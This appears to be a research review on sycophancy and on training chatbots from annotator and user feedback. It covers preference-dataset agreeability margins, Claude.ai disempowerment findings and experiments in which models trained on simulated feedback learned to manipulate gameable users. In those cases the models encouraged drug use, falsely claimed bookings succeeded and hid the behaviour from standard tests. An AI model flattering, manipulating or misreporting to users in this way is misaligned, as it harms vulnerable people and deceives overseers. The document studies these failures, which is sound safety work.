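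The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the typical question, two experts agreed with each other at 0.58, while crowdworkers agreed with the experts at only 0.33. The language model the researchers chose for the main comparison agreed with the experts at 0.60. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026).

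Expertise therefore improved agreement. The crowdworkers who rated one set of conversations had received an hour of instruction but still fell short of the experts, even on whether a reply tried to explore the person's feelings. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap either. Crowdworkers also gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which the researchers attribute partly to a habit of crediting good intentions. Raters with that habit would favour a chatbot that sounds as if it cares.

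*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view of untrained people, who reliably recognised replies that met accepted standards as more empathic. Ordinary readers may therefore be able to tell good support from poor when the difference is clear, while still disagreeing with experts about degree.

In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how it made them feel. Crowdworkers matched these ratings better than the experts did on six of the nine questions, at 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers and the people who asked for support may both simply have been generous. Still, crowdworkers may be the better choice for a developer who wants to predict what users will like, though their ratings would pass on users' weakness for warmth along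 with their preferences.

Agreeing about empathy is also different from recognising rapport-building. The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as questions and advice, and less about whether a reply showed real understanding. To recognise rapport-building, an annotator has to judge how the warmth affects the user's opinion of the answers, which is even less visible. The conversations were also short exchanges between strangers, with typical lengths from 2 to 13 turns across the sets.

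None of these studies tested annotators on long conversations with a chatbot, for example by asking them to read weeks of one user's chats and identify where warmth had begun to replace quality. Such a test would be expensive, since a participant in Kirk and colleagues' trial produced 100 to 200 minutes of conversation in a month. Experts might do well with the full record, but these studies provide no evidence that they would.

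### Whether a taste for warmth is a real preference

Some users may like a warm chatbot, and if so, a developer who trains on their approval is giving them what they want. People choose friendly doctors and hairdressers without anyone calling it exploitation. On this view, an annotator who gives warm responses lower ratings is imposing her own taste on users who know what they want.

Some evidence supports the objection. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions were still more engaging than the cold ones after twenty sessions, and people felt slightly better after talking to them. The researchers also grouped participants by how their feelings changed over the month. The largest group, 45 per cent, came to like their chatbot more and feel sadder at parting from it, which looks like ordinary fondness.

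Another 23 per cent felt sadder at parting although they liked the chatbot less. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of dependence, because these people wanted the chatbot more while enjoying it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. This doesn't by itself make the preference false, since people enjoy many things that do nothing for their health, but it removes one reason to treat the attachment as a sign of benefit.

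Users' later endorsement would be a better test than their approval at the time. A developer could randomly assign users a warm or a cool version of the model for a month, then withdraw it for a while. The developer would then show them answers from both versions, tell them how much less accurate the warmth had made the answers, and ask which version they would rather have had. If they still chose the warm one, the original ratings expressed a preference that the developer could reasonably train on, but if they disowned those ratings after learning what had influenced them, the model had exploited them through its warmth.

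The break matters because attachment can itself lead people to endorse it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who felt sadder at parting were also more interested in future AI companionship, so asking them on the last day would partly measure the attachment that the test is supposed to assess. The test needs no break for the manipulative farewells, because most people who kept typing after one were still trying to leave.

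## What the recorded preferences of annotators and users reward

Whatever raters notice, training uses only their recorded choices, and researchers can study these directly because several large collections are public.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early analysis by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 team labelled linguistic features of the answers and used a regression to find which ones predicted the choice. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The team also found that some sycophantic features increased when they optimised Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model.

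These results supported the view that models flatter people because people reward it. But many users' beliefs are correct, like the one about the Danube, and a good rater will choose answers that agree with those beliefs. Raters could therefore prefer answers that match the user's beliefs because they like flattery, because users are usually right, or for both reasons.

### Agreement in three sets of choices

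Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to tell these explanations apart. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, to identify the claims in each user's message and label how well founded each one was, using categories such as valid, contested, invalid and unverifiable. They also used Gemini to score each answer's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation).

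They applied this method to three sets of choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose one of four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice into three pairs, each containing the chosen answer and one of the others.

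Their main measure is the win–loss margin. If S⁺ is the score of the answer that the rater preferred and S⁻ is the score of the other one, then

margin = P(S⁺ > S⁻) − P(S⁺ < S⁻)

A margin of zero means that raters chose the more agreeable answer as often as the less agreeable one. Ties count for neither answer, so a dataset with many ties will have a margin close to zero even if its raters have a clear preference in the remaining pairs.

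| Dataset | Margin | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

When two answers differed in agreeability, raters in all three datasets slightly favoured the more agreeable one. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Arena's voters each chose it about 59 per cent of the time, and Community Alignment's annotators chose it about 52 per cent. HH-RLHF's margin is larger than Arena's only because HH-RLHF has fewer ties.

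A 59 per cent preference for the more agreeable answer can still matter in training. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a reward model that fitted this preference exactly would score the more agreeable answer about 0.36 points higher, and training could amplify the difference. In practice, many other things distinguish the answers, including whether the user was right.

### When the user was wrong

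The table below gives the margin for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
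| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

A developer would want some of this leaning towards agreement. The margins on valid claims are positive in every dataset, and an answer that disputes a valid claim is usually worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also directly counted cases of inappropriate agreement, in which an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback, in which an answer strongly challenges a valid claim.

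In Arena, preferred answers showed inappropriate agreement slightly more often than rejected ones (by 2.0 percentage points) and inappropriate pushback less often (by 4.1 points). Voters thus avoided inappropriate pushback about twice as strongly as they favoured inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF the two differences were about the same size (2.3 and 2.5 points), and in Community Alignment both were below one point.

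The datasets differ most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as when a user gives an unfair account of a quarrel and wants to hear that he was right. Crowdworkers' preference for agreement nearly disappeared on such claims, whereas Arena's voters showed their strongest preference for it. Cheng and colleagues' participants behaved more like Arena's voters, giving higher ratings to replies that affirmed them in their own conflicts.

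These figures may rest on few comparisons, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100. With about 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points, so the Arena result would still be clearly positive, but the +3.4 and −2.3 could both be zero.

Stakes had opposite effects in the two older datasets. As the user's claim became more consequential, Arena's margin rose from +7.8 to +16.3 per cent, while HH-RLHF's fell from +12.5 to +2.9. Community Alignment's hardly changed, from +1.0 to +1.8. Arena and HH-RLHF possibly differ because an Arena voter with a serious problem of her own may badly want a particular answer, while a crowdworker playing the part of a user has nothing to lose by hearing that the user is wrong. The study didn't test this, and the high-stakes questions in Arena and HH-RLHF may have little in common.

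The researchers also recorded whether each user seemed open to disagreement, and margins were generally larger when the user was defensive or wanted validation. For valid claims in Arena, the margin was +21.8 per cent with defensive users and +13.4 per cent with users who invited criticism. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5 per cent, so they chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Arena users vote on the answers to their own prompts, and those who invited criticism seem to have wanted it. In HH-RLHF, the margin for invalid claims from users who invited criticism was +6.7 per cent.

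### What differs besides the raters

The groups judged different material, so these margins do not establish that volunteers are easier to flatter than crowdworkers, or that Community Alignment's annotators are the hardest to flatter. About 92 per cent of the HH-RLHF examples contained factual claims, compared with 59 per cent in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37 per cent of the Community Alignment examples, 13 per cent of HH-RLHF's and 10 per cent of Arena's. Arena also had the largest share of defensive users.

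Comparing margins for the same type of claim removes some of this difference, but the answers differed too. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written or more accurate. Community Alignment's high rate of ties suggests that its four answers were often about equally agreeable, so its annotators may have had fewer chances to reward agreement.

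The raters also had different tasks. A volunteer in Arena chooses whichever answer she likes better, while a crowdworker in HH-RLHF chooses the more helpful one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the framing of the task may have led Community Alignment's annotators to think more explicitly about values. If so, changing the instructions could reduce the reward for flattery even with the same annotators. The data can't show whether the instructions, the annotators or the answers caused the difference. Language does not seem to explain it, because the margin in the English-language part of Community Alignment was only +0.7 per cent.

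Even Community Alignment's annotators favoured agreement in some cases where they shouldn't have. Among those in the United States, the margin in favour of agreement was +10.1 per cent on invalid factual claims (375 pairs) and −14.2 per cent on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities (267 pairs). An overall margin close to zero can therefore result from opposite preferences on different kinds of claim. Three of the Meta researchers also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best, so they had an interest in the result.

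Another weakness is that a model did the grading. The grading method matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test items. But when two other models graded many of the same pairs, the three models often disagreed about which answer was more agreeable (kappa was between 0.29 and 0.41 for each pair of graders). With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, Arena's margin was larger than HH-RLHF's (+10.2 against +7.1 per cent), and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the two were equal at +9.2 per cent. Community Alignment had the smallest margin with all three graders, so its last place is more certain than the order of the other two.

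All of these people also knew they were choosing between answers. Arena's voters ask their own questions, as product users do, but voting is the purpose of the site, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up is usually in the middle of doing something else. The three datasets are therefore better evidence of how a rater's role affects their choices than of how being unaware that they are a rater does.

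### What Claude's users approved of

The closest evidence on ordinary users comes from the 2026 study of Claude.ai by Sharma and colleagues. They studied disempowerment, which is broader than flattery. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A chat seldom reveals what someone values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower.

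They looked for three kinds of potential in 1.5 million consumer conversations, using Clio, a tool that analyses chats while preserving users' privacy:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In some chats, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the assistant. Claude sometimes declared a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user.
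- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. All three kinds were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. The researchers also looked for conditions that make harm more likely, and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300.

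Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline for each of the three kinds. Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that might harm them, which would make their ratings dangerous to train on.

This is only a correlation between types of conversation and ratings. Someone who asks for help with a break-up may be more grateful than someone debugging a program, whatever the assistant says, and the flagged conversations were mostly about personal matters. A user who gets the ready-made message they requested also has a legitimate reason to approve. The researchers allow that the result could reflect a robust human wish to defer. The result is stronger evidence that users approve of potentially harmful answers than that flattery in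 particular earned their approval.

Comparing answers to the same request avoids the problem that some users are more grateful than others. Sharma and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by using a preference model trained explicitly to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, the model sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user, and it did not robustly discourage such answers.

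The preference model sometimes prefers the more disempowering answer. This shows that it doesn't reliably protect against disempowerment, but not that it pushes an assistant towards it. A model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would prefer the more disempowering answer about half the time, so one that sometimes does so could still favour the less disempowering answer overall. The unreliability is a problem if a developer also trains on thumbs-up ratings, because the preference model can't be counted on to offset users' approval of harmful answers.

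Users can also approve of an answer at the time and think differently later. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, recognising that the words were not their own. A typical remark was "It wasn't me". If such a user had pressed thumbs-up when the draft appeared, the regret would not have changed the rating. These cases are a naturally occurring version of the test of later endorsement, although the study doesn't establish how often people regretted an answer they had rated highly.

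From late 2024 to late 2025, a growing share of the rated conversations had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Whatever the cause, these conversations would have more influence on a model trained on the later ratings than on one trained on the earlier ratings.

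### Whether ratings are the source of the problem

Raters' slight preference for agreement may not be the main reason models are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training. Few developers release a model's intermediate versions, so the researchers used three small models whose developers do: OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face.

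Each model starts as a base model that can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, it learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a stage called preference training here. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also go through reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The final SmolLM3 is a blend of two versions.

Yang and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they challenged a model's correct answers to maths and medical questions and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. In the second, a user stated an opinion and the model had to take a side, so a neutral model would agree with the user 50 per cent of the time. The third averaged the rates at which models giving personal advice validated the user emotionally, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's assumptions.

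| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
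| Sycophancy in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was about a quarter of a point. After SFT, every model already had at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

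Some individual results changed more than the averages. One part of the advice test used forum posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of validating these posters from 74.0 to 87.6 per cent, but lowered SmolLM3's from 61.4 to 51.7 per cent. Preference training can evidently change a particular behaviour substantially in either direction, depending on the data.

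The advice test also counts behaviour that isn't always a fault. On open-ended questions, human advisers validated the user emotionally in 19 per cent of their answers, and the models did so in 65 to 84 per cent after SFT. Some of the increase during SFT is probably ordinary politeness, which may be welcome when the user has done nothing wrong. Applying Bhattacharjee and colleagues' distinction between appropriate and inappropriate agreement would show how much of it is a real failure.

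#### What the training data contained

To find out where the models' sycophancy came from, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes siding with the user from not doing so. They checked that adding the pattern generally made the model's answers more sycophantic, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. On this measure, preference data was more sycophantic than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for OLMo 3, less sycophantic for Tülu 3, and equally sycophantic for SmolLM3. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs.

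This part of the study is less convincing than the tests of behaviour. The highest-scoring dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of mathematical problems about invented characters, such as working out the price of tickets for a Mr Johnson who takes his children swimming. Solving these problems involves no flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people, so the measure probably picks up more than sycophancy.

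The number of examples is also a poor guide to how much a model learns from each stage. In SFT, a model imitates the example answer, whereas in preference training it learns from the difference between two answers. Preferred answers scored higher on sycophancy than rejected ones for all three models, which is consistent with the positive margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human choices. However, training on these slightly sycophantic preferences often failed to make the models more sycophantic.

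#### Whose preferences these were

Whether this result applies to human raters depends on whether people made the choices. Yang and colleagues describe preference training in general as learning from pairs that humans have annotated. But the title of one of SmolLM3's two preference datasets names two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. This suggests that those models wrote the answers, and possibly that the developers assumed the larger model's answer was better without asking anyone to compare them. SmolLM3's preference data also derives from Tülu 3's, so SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 are not independent tests of what preference data does.

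If models supplied many of the preferences, the study can't rule out that human raters' preferences make models more sycophantic. It would still show that a model can become highly sycophantic before it learns from any preference pairs, and that these particular pairs added little sycophancy. It would not show what would happen after training the same models on crowdworkers' choices or users' thumbs-up ratings.

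Replacing human judges with models doesn't necessarily remove the reward for agreement either. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers then trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that followed these instructions and one with a judge that followed instructions favouring the opposite value.

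Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases. The average rate was 39.9 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite instructions. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows how a model judge can teach sycophancy, but it does not measure how often this happens.

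Human approval could also have shaped the three open models earlier. Yang and colleagues note that much of the SFT data came from frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training. If the frontier models had learned to please their raters, a smaller model could learn to do the same by imitating their answers. Sycophancy that seemed to come from SFT would then have originated in the frontier models' preference training.

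As a first check, the researchers scored the Stanford Human Preferences datasets and found that they activated the sycophancy pattern less than either the SFT or the preference data. This somewhat supports their view that human preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. But a low score reflects how the answers are written, so it does not show which answers people reward when a more flattering one is available.

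A more direct test would train separate copies of one model on annotators' and users' choices between the same answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed human choices but trained no models on them, so their margins measure what the data favours, not how much sycophancy training on it would produce. They also found that 14 finished models agreed inappropriately more often when a profile of the user came just before the question, so training isn't the only influence.

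## How a model can exploit one user but only the average annotator

A profile placed before a question gives the model information about the user, but not about an annotator who may later judge the answer. Williams and colleagues consider annotators' feedback harder to game than users' for this reason. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tactics that work on average across the pool. Users, however, reveal their worries, opinions and knowledge in their messages, and some chatbots also store facts about them between conversations, a feature usually called memory.

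To exploit this information, a model needs no plan. Training only has to link certain kinds of answer to certain messages or stored facts.

### Why it pays to know the judge

An invented example shows how much this information can matter. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's users are gameable, meaning harmful tactics can get them to give positive feedback. The model can answer each user honestly or manipulatively, and users rate the answers from 0 to 1.

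| Policy | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Manipulative with gameable users only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

The first average is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.6, and the others are calculated the same way. A model that can't identify its judge has to treat everyone alike, so it does best by being honest, but one that can recognise the gameable users does slightly better by manipulating them and staying honest with the rest.

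The average gain is only 0.012, which a developer could easily overlook. But all of it comes from the targeted chats, where the rating triples from 0.3 to 0.9. Because these chats are rare, training seldom rewards manipulation, but the rewards are large. The other chats don't counteract them because the model behaves differently there.

The same reasoning applies to any number of groups and answers. If w is a group's share of the ratings and r(a) is that group's average rating of answer a, the best achievable averages are

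Judge unknown: max over a of Σ w × r(a)

Judge known: Σ w × (max over a of r(a))

A model that has information about which group is judging can get at least as much reward on average as one that must give every group the same answer, and it can get more unless a single answer is best for every group. This is also why personalisation can be useful, since a beginner and an expert may need different explanations.

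The model doesn't have to be certain that a user is gameable either. If the probability is q, the expected reward is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) for manipulation and 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) for honesty, so manipulation has the higher expected reward once q exceeds 40 per cent. A cue has to be about 33 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise q from 2 to 40 per cent. Few single remarks are that revealing, but two independent cues that are each six times as common would be enough together, and a long chat or a stored profile may contain many cues.

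Anonymity would stop protecting annotators if more than 40 per cent of them responded as the gameable users do. Manipulating everyone would then earn the model more reward than honesty, even if it knew nothing about any of them. So anonymity protects against tactics that work on a minority, but not against convincing wrong answers like those that misled most of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

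### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a strategy. They designed four kinds of conversation in which they expected users' feedback to reward harmful answers.

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
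| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered them in one or two turns. Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama on both sets using KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

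At first, every user was gameable by design, and the model learned the behaviour in the table. Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training. Some conditions were artificial. For instance, the booking tool failed consistently, and users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

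It is especially unrealistic to assume that everyone who seeks help with a harmful habit wants the habit encouraged, so for therapy conversations the researchers mixed gameable users with others who gave better feedback. The assistant received notes on each user, as if from a memory feature, that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would weaken if that share were smaller.

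One comparison used a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small amount would help him through his shifts. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as relying heavily on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family. His message and the rest of his history were the same in both cases.

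The way the researchers chose training examples may have increased the influence of the few gameable users. If they pooled all the conversations in a round before selecting, as their outline of the algorithm implies, the 2 per cent of conversations with gameable users could have supplied up to 32 per cent of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up ratings would have a similar effect if gameable users clicked more often than others.

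### How little the model needs to know

Notes that describe a user as gullible almost reveal whom the model can exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler cues, this time with half the users gameable.

One version removed the notes but let the user's message make fairly clear which kind of user was writing. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. In a harder version, where the messages revealed little about the user, the model struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but had no trouble after two.

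In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. These figures would probably change if fewer users were gameable. With an even split, each user starts with a 50 per cent chance of being gameable. That is already above the threshold in the invented example, so the model loses little on average by sometimes manipulating the wrong user.

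In the most surprising version, the notes differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue. The model learned whom to target faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may take extra care with someone described as gullible, and so take longer to discover that manipulation is rewarded.

A cue therefore doesn't need an obvious connection to vulnerability. Even if a developer deleted every sensitive field from a stored profile, a model in training could still learn from the remaining details which users to manipulate. Real details would usually be much weaker cues, though, because no hobby or favourite colour perfectly separates gameable users from everyone else.

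Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. After training in which 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests use general prompts, which may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The safeguards the researchers tried during training worked only partly.

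### What feedback from real users has shown

No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models and collecting ratings would be expensive and could be unethical. Their results therefore don't show how many real users are gameable or how easily a model could recognise them.

The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is concerning, but it doesn't establish that the training caused the behaviour.

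Han and colleagues later tested training on real users' reactions. They used the heart classifier to train two versions of Meta's chatbot, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to a version trained without the classifier. The version trained lightly on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them, and the heavily trained version received 28 per cent more. Both became more cheerful. The heavily trained version also began saying "bye" for no reason, because messages containing that word had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart.

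The needless goodbyes look like a tactic aimed at the average user, since the model said goodbye even to people who typed gibberish. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The new tone may have suited those conversations, or the model may have learned to exploit lonely people. Han and colleagues can't tell which, because they compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user.

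A test of this size could also miss targeting. Each version received about a million prompts, and users gave a heart to roughly one message in a thousand, so the original version would have collected about 1,000 hearts. If 2 per cent of users were gameable and gave hearts at the usual rate, about 20 of those hearts would come from them. Doubling that number would raise the total by 2 per cent, well within the test's margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. To find targeting, a developer would have to identify a possibly vulnerable group in advance and examine how the model treats it.

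*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved, over 15 versions, the model behind the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained separate models to predict how users would react to a response, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Each predictor's input was the character's description, the conversation so far and the new response.

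The predictors partly scored the conversation instead of the response. They learned to use the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or an image request, as a shortcut, and relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A score learned from real behaviour can therefore reflect information about the user.

However, a shortcut that raises every answer's score equally doesn't reward targeting. The predictor rewards targeting only if it learns that a tactic works better on some users than on others. Nie and colleagues did not test whether their predictors learned this. They also judged the predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select examples for the model to imitate.

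### When the model can identify its annotators

Williams and colleagues make an exception for annotators who talk to the model before rating it, because the model can adapt to what they reveal. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to the model before rating it when they produced the HH-RLHF data.

Nie and colleagues used both static and interactive annotation. In static annotation, an annotator reads a finished conversation and judges the last response. In interactive annotation, she talks to a character and evaluates its responses after every turn. Within a few turns, the conversation contains her vocabulary, her sense of humour and her reactions to earlier answers. A reward model given this history could learn which tactics work on people who write like her.

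Meta's annotators probably revealed less about themselves than real users would, because the job partly determined what they wrote. In one task, for example, they were told to challenge the character mildly. If an annotator starts afresh each time, the model also has no memory of earlier conversations to use.

The reward models' accuracy roughly indicates how predictable these annotators were. By the end of 2024, Meta's reward model predicted 74.6 per cent of choices in static annotation but only 65.0 per cent in interactive annotation. If annotators' messages had revealed their tastes, the interactive choices might have been easier to predict. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations are harder because they change as they go along.

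Even when annotators never talk to the model, the subject or language of a question can also indicate which group will rate the answer. For example, a developer might send medical questions to physicians and Hindi conversations to Hindi speakers. Training could then favour jargon in one subject and reassurance in another, depending on what each group rewards. On medical questions, the model would be exploiting the average physician rather than the average annotator, though it still couldn't target an individual physician.

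A small pool weakens the protection in another way, because its average may reflect a weakness that a larger population doesn't share. Suppose 30 per cent of potential annotators would reward some tactic, and the model gains from it only if more than 40 per cent of the pool does. A developer that picks ten annotators at random has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least five who reward it. With 1,000 annotators, the chance of exceeding 40 per cent is practically zero.

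Developers don't pick annotators at random, though, and even a large pool may share a weakness if its members come from one supplier. Williams and colleagues did not vary the number of annotators, so the effect of a small pool is an inference from the arithmetic.

Users can also be nearly anonymous. Someone who turns off memory and asks for the boiling point of ethanol reveals almost nothing about what would persuade them. The protection depends on how much the model can learn about the person judging its answers, and paid raters tend to reveal less, though not always.

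### What models already do with a profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how strongly finished models respond to information about a user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each from the point of view of an invented person and designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. They then gave 14 models the messages with and without background about that person.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase.

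The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of other conversation came between the profile and the message. The profile added 3.87 points after unrelated questions about mathematics and science, and 1.82 after a conversation with the same invented person, which may itself have conveyed much of what the profile contained. Personal conversation without a profile also raised the rate by about two points, even when it came from a different person, so some of the increase does not depend on knowing who the user is.

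The models also responded to cues in the message itself. Without any added background, they agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

These results measure how models behave in use. Users didn't rate the answers, and the experiment didn't train models on such ratings, so it can't show that models learned to agree with certain people because those people rewarded them for it. A model might instead have learned from ordinary text to match the views of the person it is addressing.

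But the results show that a profile can already change a model's answers in ways some users would reward. Training on ratings of those answers could strengthen the connection between the profile and the model's agreement with the user. Annotators could mark such agreement down, but only if the developer shows them answers the model wrote with access to the profile.

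## What happens when the two signals are added together

A developer that has ratings from both annotators and users can train on both. The simplest method is to train a reward model on each group's ratings, put the two scores on the same scale, and add them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

total reward = (1 − w) × annotator score + w × user score

The weight w sets how much users' ratings count relative to annotators', from only annotators' at w = 0 to only users' at w = 1. Adding the two ratings is appealing because one group may mark down what the other rewards.

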